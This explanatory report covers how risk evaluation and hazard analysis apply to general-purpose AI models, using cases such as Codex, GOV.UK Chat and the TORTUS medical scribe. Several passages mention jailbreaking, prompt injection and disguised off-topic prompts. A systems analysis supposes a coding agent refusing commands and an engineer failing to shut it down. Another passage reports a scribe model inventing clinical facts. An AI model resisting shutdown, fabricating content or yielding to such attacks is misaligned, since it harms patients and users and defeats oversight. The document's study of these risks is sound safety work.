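# Applying application-specific risk evaluation to general-purpose AI models

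## Why a model with many uses is hard to assess

Application-specific risk evaluation judges the risk of an AI system in one stated application, or use, with its own task, users, setting and consequences. An evaluator looks for the application's hazards, which are the conditions that can lead to harm. The evaluator then estimates the risk of each hazard, which combines how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be, and picks controls to lower the risk, such as an output filter, a usage rule or a person who reviews each decision.

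Application-specific risk evaluation starts from an application, but a general-purpose model is not built for a particular one. It is trained on broad data, can do many different tasks, and can be built into many products. The main examples are language models and multimodal models, which also handle images or sound. The developer trains the model, and a deployer, often a different organisation, uses it in an application that the developer may never have thought of.

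### One task or many

IDx-DR, a medical device that reached the US market in 2018, shows how clearly a system's use and results can be defined when it has one task. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that diabetes causes. According to University of Iowa Research Park (2018), health care providers may use it only with the Topcon NW400 camera, on adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months, according to I.M. Matters' *First AI device approved to detect diabetic retinopathy* (2018).

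Testing such a device is hard work, but it is clear what to test. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, the study behind the authorisation, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre. The device had to exceed two thresholds set in advance, 85% sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) and 82.5% specificity (the share of people without it whom it clears). It scored 87.2% and 90.7%, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it on those results. Developers still test devices this way. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, evaluated a newer single-task system in three trials with over 1,200 patients.

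A general-purpose model has many uses because it learns differently from a task-specific system such as IDx-DR. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference. Developers of a task-specific system choose a task, collect inputs paired with the right answers, and train the system to reproduce those answers. Developers of a language model hide words in ordinary text and train the model to predict them, so the hidden words serve as the answers and nobody has to specify a task. In learning to predict words well, the model builds an internal representation of language that is also useful for a wide range of tasks it wasn't trained on. The same model can help screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. The risks differ with each use. The screening may be discriminatory,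 the stories may contain unsuitable material, the legal documents may include invented citations, and the code may have security holes.

### Four kinds of adaptation

People rarely use a model by itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Fitting a model to an application is called adaptation, and it takes four forms.

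- Instructions: the deployer writes a standing text, the system prompt, which the model receives along with each user's question.
- Added documents: software searches a chosen store of documents for passages that bear on the question and passes them to the model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.
- Connected tools: the deployer lets the model operate other software, such as a web browser or a database. An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a goal with such tools over many steps.
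- Further training: the developer or deployer trains the model again on narrower data, for instance a large collection of radiology images, and so changes the model itself.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about its published guidance, combines a language model with instructions, documents and tools. The model is the same one that Anthropic's chatbot Claude runs on, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). The government did no further training on it, according to the official record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The system prompt tells the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). A search step supplies the relevant passages from a store that held roughly 100,000 pages in October 2025. In a tool-calling step, the model sorts each message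 (a greeting, a request for advice, a question that the guidance can answer) and chooses a response strategy from a fixed set. The team also built two layers of guardrails, which are software that screens for unwanted content. One blocks inappropriate questions before the model answers, and the other checks the answer before the user sees it.

MedGemma 1.5, which accepts images, is an example of further training. Google started from Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, and trained it on medical material that included about 600,000 examples of chest X-rays and reports from a hospital system in India. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives its accuracy on EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs, as 76.8%, compared with 63.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model from Google. On questions about skin conditions, Gemini 3 Pro did better, scoring 84.0% compared with 73.5% for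 MedGemma 1.5. MedGemma 1.5 also scored lower than the previous version of MedGemma on one set of questions about biomedical research, with accuracy falling from 73.4% to 67.6%. Google says developers should not deploy the model without further clinical training of their own.

Neither adaptation made a general-purpose model as narrow as IDx-DR. Google designed the first MedGemma models to keep the strong general abilities of Gemma 3, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). The government's record for GOV.UK Chat lists the risk of "jailbreaking", in which a user gets the chatbot to produce something outside its intended use. Outside testers found the chatbot resilient on the whole but noted that nobody can guarantee that every such attempt will fail. Adaptation changes what a model will usually do in an application, but it does not reliably remove everything else the model can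 do.

### What the evaluator takes for granted

Application-specific evaluation assumes that the evaluator knows the task, the inputs fall within a bounded range, the users are identifiable, and the consequences of a mistake are foreseeable. IDx-DR meets all four assumptions so readily that they are easy to overlook. The consequences of its mistakes, for example, are foreseeable: a patient whose case is missed may wait a year for the next screening, and a false alarm leads to a visit to a specialist.

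The first difficulty is identifying the task to assess. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) gives the example of a single model used in two products, one that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and one that chats about the image and the pathology report. Even within one product, a model's open-ended ability to take on new tasks can make it hard to confirm the limits of the intended use (in product law, the related term "intended purpose" means the use that the maker states). The FDA sets its requirements according to risk, which it judges partly by intended use, so it struggles to assess the risk of a device whose intended use is unclear.

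When users can type anything or upload any picture, a model's inputs are no longer bounded. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sought comments and set no policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency thinks these devices may differ from others because they can accept open-ended inputs, produce variable outputs, perform several subtasks and change over time. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that testing methods suited to software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" depend on a representative sample of both, and that for generative AI the range may be too large to sample.

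Users can change faster than the product does. Operators in the IDx-DR trial received standardised training before the study began, whereas GOV.UK Chat requires no special skills. In October 2025, the chatbot's official record described a four-week test with at most 2,000 people. Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that by May 2026 the government had opened it to everyone signed in to its app, which had 563,000 registered users. An evaluator who had studied the users in the October test would have had to repeat that work for the new users.

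Wang and colleagues argue that the developer of a task-specific system often works with the customer and so knows, or can foresee, the harms that might result. The developer of a general-purpose model is much further removed from any harm, and many of the model's uses are hard or even impossible to foresee. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about regulators and policymakers, who also find it difficult to track all the applications of a single model.

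### A clear target, proper scope and reproducibility

Wang and colleagues argue that when these assumptions hold, an evaluation has three useful properties. It has a clear target, because the system has an objective and the evaluator can measure how well the system meets it. It has proper scope, because the evaluator can define the possible inputs and intended uses and check that the test covers them. It is also reproducible, because a second evaluator with the same inputs, outputs and metrics can repeat the test and get the same result. In their view, evaluations of general-purpose models lack all three properties.

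A general-purpose model has no single intended task to evaluate. A language model is trained to predict the next word, but nobody deploys it for that purpose. Evaluators therefore use model-level evaluation, testing the model by itself, before or apart from any particular application. They measure general capabilities such as reasoning or linguistic understanding, typically with sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. These questions often bear little resemblance to the work people give the model, so scores on them are weak evidence of how it will perform on real tasks.

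An assessment of a general-purpose model has no fixed scope because the setting changes with each use. Whether an output does harm depends partly on how people interact with the system, the norms of the institution and the purpose of the task. Wang and colleagues argue that even a robust, standardised test of the model alone would leave out these factors, and that concrete harm comes from the combination of model and setting.

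Reproducibility is the least clear-cut of the three. Two laboratories can still check each other's work if they use the same version of a model with the same prompts and settings. But a result from one setup may not recur in another, because prompts and further training can markedly change how a model behaves on what looks like the same task. Google's MedGemma team made several such choices in its tests. It tuned its prompts by hand and found that changes to them sometimes had a significant effect on scores. It also ran its new model with the randomness turned off while leaving rival models at their default settings. Another team could repeat all of that, but a hospital that wrote its own prompt would be testing something slightly different.

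Evaluators could wait until a model has a specific application and then test that. The FDA's discussion paper contemplates roughly this approach, in which the agency would evaluate the final device as users will encounter it, not the underlying model alone. GOV.UK Chat suggests that the approach can work. Its team set six criteria, including whether an answer sticks to the retrieved guidance, is factually correct and contains everything necessary. The application thus defines what to test for and much of the scope, though the scope is still far larger than for a device with two possible results, because users may ask about any topic in British government guidance. Testing stated applications also offers little help to a developer who has to assess a model across all its uses at once, including those nobody has declared.

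### Counting risk across uses

A simple formula shows what such a developer would need to know:

Risk = sum over uses of (number of uses × chance of harmful failure × severity)

For each kind of use, an assessor multiplies how often people use the model that way by the chance that a single use ends in a harmful failure and by a score for how bad such a failure is. The total risk is the sum of these results.

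The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 99% are drafting (emails, reports and the like) and 1% are requests for health advice. Drafting fails harmfully 1% of the time, with a severity of 1. Health advice fails harmfully 5% of the time, with a severity of 100. Now suppose health advice grows to 3% of sessions while the total stays the same.

| Use | Sessions before | Risk before | Sessions after | Risk after |
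|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drafting | 990,000 | 9,900 | 970,000 | 9,700 |
| Health advice | 10,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 59,900 | 1,000,000 | 159,700 |

The total risk is now more than two and a half times what it was, entirely because people asked for a different task in 20,000 sessions. Yet the average failure rate has risen only from 1.04% to 1.12%, which a team could easily mistake for noise. The average weights every failure equally, whereas the total risk weights a failure in health advice a hundred times as heavily as a failure in drafting. The model has the same training and the same failure rate at each task as before, so a developer who repeated last year's tests would get the same results.

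Health advice is an emerging use in this example, meaning one that was absent or rare at the last risk assessment and has since grown. The formula does not detect such uses, because a use missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it may be. The formula also works poorly for harm that does not arise one session at a time. That includes much of what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risk, the large-scale risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

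Even so, the illustration raises two practical questions. The first is whether controls made for single applications can be used on a model like this. A guardrail that halved the failures in health advice would have removed 25,000 from the original total, while one that halved the failures in drafting would have removed only 4,950. A control aimed at health advice can therefore be well worth having, provided that it correctly identifies sessions about health and still works when people phrase their questions in ways its designers did not expect. The second question is whether an organisation's internal risk framework, its written rules for identifying, rating, controlling and reviewing AI risks, can keep up as the uses of the model change. An organisation that rated this model when health advice made up 1% of sessions would keep using the figure of 59,900 failures until it did a new count.

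## Running a hazard analysis on one use of a language model

The failure rates and severity scores in the example of drafting and health advice were invented. To get real ones, an assessor can use hazard analysis, a technique from safety-critical engineering for identifying which conditions could make a system cause harm and which to address first. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for Codex, a language model it had trained further on public code from GitHub. Codex wrote code from plain English instructions. The team analysed it as customers would reach it through an API, a connection that lets other companies build a model into their own products.

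### From capability tests to a decision

Engineers usually start a hazard analysis knowing roughly what their system can do and how it fails. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the team tested its capabilities first. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It could write a single function or module, but not a program that it had to divide into several modules. It also failed to coordinate processes that run at the same time. The team concluded that Codex could not do tasks such as turning the requirements for an aircraft into code.

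Next, the team listed sources of hazards under six headings: applications, alignment (whether the model does what the user intends), system design, legal oversight, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. Under alignment, for example, they noted that Codex tended to continue faulty code with more faulty code. Under system design, they included the risk that programmers might trust Codex too much and stop checking its code ("falling asleep at the wheel").

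The team then gave each hazard a severity number. They wrote new severity definitions because the standard ones did not cover harms such as discrimination, manipulation or bad decisions based on false information.

- 1, catastrophic: death, permanent total disability or irreversible and significant environmental damage.
- 2, critical: permanent partial disability, discriminatory harm that may put several people in hospital, or an error with consequences for many people.
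- 3, major: injury to a few people, or an error with consequences for a few.
- 4, minor: injury or error with no long-term harm.

A letter for probability followed, from A (frequent) through B (probable), C (occasional) and D (remote) to E (improbable). The team took this scale from a US military safety standard. It had too little data to calculate most probabilities, so it estimated them with the help of the capability tests. The number and letter together form the hazard risk index, which assessors look up in a table to find the decision. Laid out as a grid, the Codex index looks like this:

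| Severity | A Frequent | B Probable | C Occasional | D Remote | E Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 2 Critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 3 Major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
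| 4 Minor | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means the organisation must stop operations and fix the problem at once. "Undesirable" means upper management must decide whether to accept the risk. "Acceptable with review" requires management to look at the hazard, and "acceptable" requires nothing further.

The value of a control therefore depends on the hazard's starting position in the index. Cutting a catastrophic hazard from frequent to occasional is a large improvement, yet the decision is still to stop. Elsewhere in the index, a change of one letter is enough to change the decision. The bottom row is also more lenient than the sum in the earlier example, where enough small failures could outweigh a rare large one. In the index, a minor hazard is never rated worse than "acceptable with review", however many people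 it affects.

### Biased code, before and after controls

One of Khlaaf and colleagues' sample entries concerns biased code. A programmer asks Codex for code that classifies people by gender, and Codex suggests a program that allows only two answers. If the programmer accepts the suggestion, the finished application will misgender some of its users. The team rated this hazard 2B (critical and probable), which the index classes as unacceptable, and noted that who bears the harm matters as well as its severity and frequency.

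The entry lists four controls: rules on who may use Codex and for what, blocking of certain suggestions, documentation of the model's limits, and more careful selection of training data. According to the paper, completing the letter "f" as "female", for example, would not always be appropriate, but it would be more reasonable once the user had typed "fem". With controls in place, the team rated the hazard again as 2C. The probability fell from probable to occasional, but the severity stayed at 2 because misgendering does the same harm to a person whether it happens often or rarely. To check that the controls worked, the team proposed continued evaluation and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad outputs.

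A rating of 2C is still undesirable, and someone in upper management has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety-engineering practice to advanced AI, calls this person the risk owner. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an organisation weighs the safety a control would add against its cost.

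The weak point is the move from B to C. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that how far each control lowers a rating is an open question, which evaluators would have to settle over time. Yet the decision depends on that rating. If the team had judged that biased code was still probable after the controls, OpenAI would have had to stop under the index.

### One false statement in two applications

A furniture shop uses a language model to write product descriptions, and a clinic uses the same model on its website to advise people about their symptoms. The hazard in both cases is a confidently worded false statement in the model's output. The ratings that follow are illustrative, and nobody has assessed either product.

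| Use | Result if the reader believes it | Rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | A customer orders a table that does not fit and sends it back | 4B | Acceptable with review |
| Symptom advice | A person having a heart attack stays at home | 1C | Unacceptable |

The shop's error is more probable than the clinic's but receives the milder decision. To get the same decision, the clinic would have to make its error improbable (1E). The shop's rating could also change if the shop started to sell food, because a description that wrongly called a cake nut-free could kill someone.

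Researchers have begun to rate the severity of harm from chatbot answers in roughly this way. In *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, a nurse reviewed medical chatbot answers that had often been misclassified, some as risky when they were not and some the reverse. The nurse scored each answer from 1 to 5 for the harm a patient could suffer by following it. The exercise was preliminary, with one nurse and five question-and-answer pairs, but it shows that an assessor can judge severity once they know who will act on the answer.

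Probability varies with the use as well. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* gives hallucination rates (how often a model produces false or invented content) from about 1% or 2% for note-taking under tight constraints to more than 60% for open-ended clinical cases. An assessor who applied the note-taking rate to the clinical cases could underestimate the probability of hallucination by a factor of 30 or more.

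A developer who rates the model before anyone has chosen an application has less information. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a public hazard log for AI systems and has developers score only the probability of each hazard, on the grounds that nobody can judge impact without knowing the use or the operating environment. The resulting rating has a letter for probability but no number for impact.

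### How a rating ages

Another Codex entry considered that a hostile state or political group might use Codex to help build a weapon or an aerospace system, and that people might die. The team rated this 1E (worst severity, lowest probability), acceptable with review, because Codex "currently" could not go beyond narrow, tightly specified tasks. It proposed limiting how many requests a user could make and how far Codex could write functions that depend on other functions. With those controls, the rating became 3E.

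The second rating is odd because it leads to the same decision as the first and lowers the severity but not the probability. A limit on requests might make a weapon harder to build, but it probably would not make the finished weapon less deadly.

More importantly, the reason for the E is out of date, because coding models have long done more than write single functions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses a model that works alongside a company's software engineer, writing code and running shell commands, which operate the computer directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that plan, use tools and assist with flight operations, among other work.

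If assessors now judged the weapons hazard to be remote, its rating would be 1D and upper management would have to decide whether to accept it. If they judged it occasional, the rating would be 1C and the index would require them to stop. The rating could change in this way even though the description of the hazard stayed the same. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that the risk might grow as the model advanced, and they named continuous evaluation of its capabilities as the check, so the rating is reliable only if it is properly reviewed.

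### Why methods for broken parts fit badly

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) critiques the safety methods that AI researchers had been borrowing, including Khlaaf's own. She wrote it for Trail of Bits, a security company, a year after the Codex paper, on which she was first author.

One of the methods she criticizes is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) explains that engineers who use FMEA examine every component of a system, ask how each could fail and predict the effects. The method suits hardware such as valves and relays, which fail at random, because engineers have measured how long these parts last on average and can plan for the failures.

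Khlaaf calls software failures systematic, meaning that they come from the design rather than from wear, and only a change to the design or the way people use it will remove them. For example, if two processes change the same stored value at the wrong moment, the error will recur whenever the timing does. A language model can invent a side effect for a drug even when every chip calculates correctly and every line of code runs as its programmer intended, so an engineer checking the parts would find none to replace.

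Software engineers cannot measure a program's failure rate as they would a valve's, so they guard against systematic failures by using stricter development methods the more dangerous a failure would be. They may use formal verification, for instance, which proves mathematically that a program has certain properties. This approach doesn't carry over well to machine-learning models because it assumes that people can predict a system's behavior from how they built it. The design of a model, Khlaaf writes, "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn", so even a perfectly built training program can produce a model that gives dangerous advice. She still wants rigorous methods for the ordinary software around a model, and cites a case in which an invalid number in the code caused uncontrolled acceleration.

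Her argument also applies to systems that work exactly as their makers intended. These can still hurt people, so an assessment that tests only whether a model follows its developer's intentions is incomplete.

For failures that arise from a whole system, Khlaaf points to methods such as system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes how analysts using STPA list the losses they want to prevent, map which people and software control which parts of the system, and then ask how each control action, or its absence, could lead to a hazard. The 2026 analysis of the coding model applies this to an engineer's power to shut the model down. Even with every component in working order, the engineer might fail to shut the model down when it stops responding in the chat window, shut it down while it is working normally, or shut it down too late,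 after it has refused several commands.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a working tool that uses language models to write hazard analyses. The analysis found calls to the model that nobody logged, two documents attributed to different model versions without notice, and a report emailed while the tool still had unresolved validation errors. Each of these hazards led to a safety requirement. The hazards are in the software around the model, so replacing the model would not fix them. STPA is good at finding such missing checks, but it does not estimate how often the model will write something false, and the letter in the Codex index requires that estimate.

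### A separate assessment for each intended use

Khlaaf's objection to the Codex framework itself is practical. She found it unclear how anyone would assess a multitude of applications this way, especially for models such as GPT-3 or Claude that do far more than write code. Headings like "application" and "system design" were too general to lead assessors to particular hazards. The Codex table, for example, lists biased code under "Application - All usages", and two teams starting from that heading could easily identify different hazards.

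Her remedy comes from automated driving, where engineers state the conditions under which a vehicle's automated functions should work properly, called the operational design domain. A system that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm, so assessors use the stated domain to decide which conditions to analyse. The domain should be defined before the search for unsafe actions. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, a case study of an automated bus, defines it in the first step of the STPA.

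Roads and weather mean little to a language model, so Khlaaf proposes five other categories.

- Application or domain, such as health, law or finance. She lists 17 areas.
- Users and agents. These include people who use the system, people whom its outputs describe, people whose data went into it, and anyone who oversees it. She distinguishes nine roles for human overseers, because a vague promise of human oversight can hide risks.
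- Vector, meaning the part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads, from sensors and training data to the user interface.
- Protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race.
- Assets, such as data, computing equipment and money.

Assessors choose one application and work through combinations of the other categories, looking for hazards in each. Khlaaf's template includes an example entry for a skin cancer classifier. The application is human health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. Some groups are missing from the training images, so the system is more likely to mistake a cancer for something harmless on non-white skin. She rates this hazard 2B. Without the prompts for training data and race, an assessor looking at the classifier's average accuracy might not have recorded it.

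This analysis takes a lot of work. For a single application, the top-level entries in her other four lists (8 kinds of people, 6 vectors, 19 characteristics and 7 assets) make 6,384 combinations. Assessors would dismiss most of them at a glance, but she asks them to consider every category, even those that seem to carry no risk. A model deployed in many domains needs a new assessment for each intended use, because the same risk can have different causes and consequences in each. An organisation with hundreds of uses would first have to decide which ones warrant this analysis.

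Khlaaf defends the separate assessments by comparing them with aviation. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and no standard procedure exists for approving a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. She thinks it is equally unproductive to insist that evaluators first work out how to test a general-purpose model for every conceivable task.

The tradition of safety cases supports her. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, quote a British defence standard that ties this argument to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". They observe that recent safety cases for the most advanced models instead examine dangerous capabilities apart from any deployment. They would keep that work, but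 join the argument about the model's capabilities to one about the system and its setting. This seems right for hazards such as help with weapons, where the person misusing the model will not have declared an application. Habli and colleagues also concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer, and that industries adopt them largely because they look sensible.

The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an aircraft's design already rules out most of what its certificate doesn't cover. A language model on a bank's help desk can still write a sonnet or comment on a rash unless something stops it, so somebody has to enforce the rule that limits its domain.

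### Can an open chat assistant have a domain?

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) advises developers to define a target domain of content they want and a set of out-of-domain content they need to actively guard against. For a product that answers medical questions, the second set would include advice on tax fraud. Poetry is also outside the target domain. It is harmless, but the developer has to decide whether enough users will ask for it to strain the system.

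A chat assistant such as ChatGPT accepts nearly any request, so its target domain is nearly everything. An operational design domain describes who the users are, what they are trying to do and what happens when an answer is wrong. The assistant's developer can list forbidden content, but that list doesn't include these facts. In Khlaaf's sense, then, an open assistant as a whole has no useful domain. An assessor can only define narrower domains within it, such as health questions from the public, and analyse each as a separate use.

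Health shows that a stated limit on a model's use may not hold in practice. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. Health Tech World's *AI chatbot risks top health tech hazard report* (2026) quotes ECRI's Rob Schluth as saying that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot "are not designed for clinical use". More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health-related answers, according to an OpenAI analysis cited in RISE Health's *AI chatbot misuse tops annual list of health technology hazards*. If each of them had one conversation and one conversation in a million went dangerously wrong, there would be more than 40 dangerous conversations a day. An assessor might call the error improbable for any one user and frequent for the product, and would have to state whether the probability letter refers to the user or the product.

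Disclaimers are the easiest way to enforce a limit on a model's use, and probably the weakest. Some evidence comes from the AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, lets companies explore regulatory problems. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) collects accounts written by the companies. One of them, Numan, offers a chatbot that coaches people on diet and habits as part of a weight-loss service. Participants in its workshop discussed versions of the chatbot that would also explain blood tests. They doubted that a disclaimer would settle what the product was for if its functions encouraged people to seek medical interpretation. They also discussed the difference between telling a user that her iron is low and telling her that she has an iron deficiency, and found no exact point at which explanation becomes diagnosis.

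The model itself can do some of the work of keeping an application within its intended use. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used written instructions to turn each of a range of models into 21 assistants with narrow purposes, then sent them questions they should have refused. The best models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, scored about 97 out of 100 on a measure that rewards both refusing off-topic questions and answering proper ones. Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, refused about 70% of plain off-topic questions but only 4% of those disguised to look relevant. Even for the leading models, the paper treats a high score as necessary but not sufficient. A deployer who relies on the model to refuse off-topic questions therefore has to test those refusals like any other control.

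### A medical scribe that left its domain

Few published studies measure a finished product's behaviour against its stated purpose. Even in medicine, *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* found that only six of the studies it reviewed (20%) analysed failures, and only one examined risks to patients. One exception is TORTUS AI's study of TORTUS, its product already used in British healthcare. The company tested it in the Airlock programme and wrote up the results.

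TORTUS transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to write the clinical note. Its intended purpose is documentation, and the company states that it does not replace a clinician's decisions on diagnosis, prescription or treatment. The hazard is that the model adds something nobody said and this influences one of those decisions. In one test, the model wrote that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, although nothing in the conversation supported this. A doctor who read that might stop considering asbestos-related lung disease.

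TORTUS AI followed a similar order, measuring the hazard before and after controls, though it did not use the Codex index or STPA. Software split each note into short passages and compared them with the transcript. A second language model then judged whether each unsupported passage could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. If at least one could, the note counted as having drifted from the product's purpose.

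The company tested two controls. The Shell looks for unsupported statements in the draft and removes or corrects them. The Context Guardrail screens the extra text that clinicians can type in, to catch instructions such as a request for a treatment plan. The table gives the share of notes that drifted.

| Controls in use | Staged consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
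| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell clearly helped in both the staged and the real consultations. The Context Guardrail reduced drift in the staged consultations, but the company's statistical analysis found no significant effect in the real ones. The results differed because every staged consultation included a prompt designed to change the model's behaviour. Real clinicians rarely try this, and only 15% of the real consultations included any typed text. An assessor who rated the guardrail on the staged tests alone would have credited it with lowering a risk that mostly had other causes in ordinary use.

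A drift rate of 20% does not mean that one in five patients was harmed. Clinicians must review every note before it enters the patient's record, and with both controls on, only a little over 1% of the passages in an average note were faulty. However, the company was testing its own product, with a language model as the judge. It had also self-certified TORTUS as a Class I medical device, and it points out that no approved body oversees how makers of such devices monitor them after release.

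Unlike an open chat assistant, TORTUS has a written purpose and a known group of users. Even so, participants in the MHRA workshop did not agree on where acceptable documentation ends and clinical decision-making begins. TORTUS AI concluded that the drift it measured could move the product into Class IIa, a higher class of device. But it set no rate of drift at which a scribe would have to be redesigned or reclassified, so it had no equivalent of the Codex table to base that decision on.

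## Sorting an organisation's many uses by risk

TORTUS AI ran a whole study on one use of one product. A ministry or a bank may have hundreds of uses, and Khlaaf's method asks assessors to consider thousands of combinations for each. Most organisations therefore sort their uses first. Anyone proposing a use of AI fills in an intake form, a reviewer assigns the use to a risk tier, and the tier determines which controls it needs. Only uses in the top tier get the full analysis. This saves much work, but if a reviewer puts a dangerous use in a low tier, nobody may look at it closely again.

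### Why a list of risks is not enough

Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) address the first step, the intake form, in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*. "Foundation model" is their term for a general-purpose model. Two aids already exist for someone filling in an intake form. Risk taxonomies list what can go wrong with AI and range from ten entries to more than a thousand. Benchmarks are standard tests of how prone a model is to a particular problem, such as biased output.

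Neither aid shows project owners which risks matter for their particular use. Hallucination, for example, may be very important when a model summarises web search results but irrelevant when it suggests story ideas.

Piorkowski and colleagues set four requirements for a framework that would fill this gap.

- It should look for risks in every part of the system. They name six parts: the broad domain (such as hiring), the specific use, its context, the data, the model and the prompt.
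- The use should decide which of those risks matter.
- Each risk should be matched to the part it comes from and to the stage of development at which somebody can recognise it. The people who chose the model may have moved on by the time others write its prompts, and they take what they know with them.
- People who know little about AI risks should be able to understand it.

Their candidate design covers five risks from an IBM taxonomy: hallucination, toxic output, prompt injection (input written to make a model do something its deployer did not intend), restrictions on how the model may be used, and personal information in data. A panel of five AI risk researchers, one of them a co-author, identified 14 conditions under which one of these risks might apply. The team turned the conditions into questions and divided them among three questionnaires. A product owner can answer the first when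 defining the use. A data scientist answers the second when the organisation acquires a model, and the third once the use and the model are known.

### One chatbot, from form to controls

In the worked example, a company wants a chatbot to answer questions at a tourist attraction's visitor centre. The project owner describes the problem, the expected users and the people the chatbot's answers could affect. The owner also states on the form whether people will write any of the input, whether malicious outsiders could use the chatbot, and whether those outsiders could see its replies. All three answers are yes, so the form flags prompt injection as a potential risk.

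Next, a data scientist looks up whether the model's developer screened the training data for hateful content, found any and removed it. If the documentation doesn't mention screening and no test results exist, Piorkowski and colleagues would flag toxic output too, though they leave that choice to the organisation. The last question is whether the model's terms permit the use.

Two of these questions have weaknesses. Developers seldom disclose much about their training data, so the toxic-output flag could apply to nearly every use of nearly every commercial model, which would make it useless for sorting them. The question about malicious users covers only people outside the company, so the risk of an employee deliberately manipulating an internal tool would not trigger the flag.

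The form produces a list of potential risks. Reviewers then use the project owner's descriptions to decide which are relevant. Piorkowski and colleagues leave ranking the risks out of scope, so the chatbot does not yet have a tier or required controls.

Suppose a federal agency runs the visitor centre at a US national park. The agency would be covered by OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office usually cited as M-25-21. It requires agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year and to apply minimum risk management practices to those that are "high-impact". The policy was still in force in August 2026, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

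The federal intake form appears in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Agencies use it to report what problem the AI should solve, what it produces, who supplied it, what data went into it and whether it involves personal information. Each agency determines the tier itself by answering one multiple-choice question, "Is the AI use case high-impact?" According to FedScoop, certain kinds of use are presumed high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for what the agency does. They include uses related to applications for federal services, biometric identification, the physical movements of robots and decisions about federal employment. Officials may still conclude that a particular use in these categories is not high-impact.

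A chatbot that gives opening hours and directions to the trails would probably not count. The agency would list it and owe none of the minimum practices, although its ordinary security and privacy rules would still apply. Now suppose the park also lets the chatbot decide who qualifies for a discounted pass. That looks like an application for a federal service, so the agency would presume the use to be high-impact. Once the chatbot was fully deployed, the agency would have to report on:

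- testing before deployment
- an assessment of the possible impacts, and an independent review
- monitoring for harmful effects
- training for the staff who operate it
- a fail-safe that limits serious harm
- a way for applicants to appeal
- consultation with users and the public.

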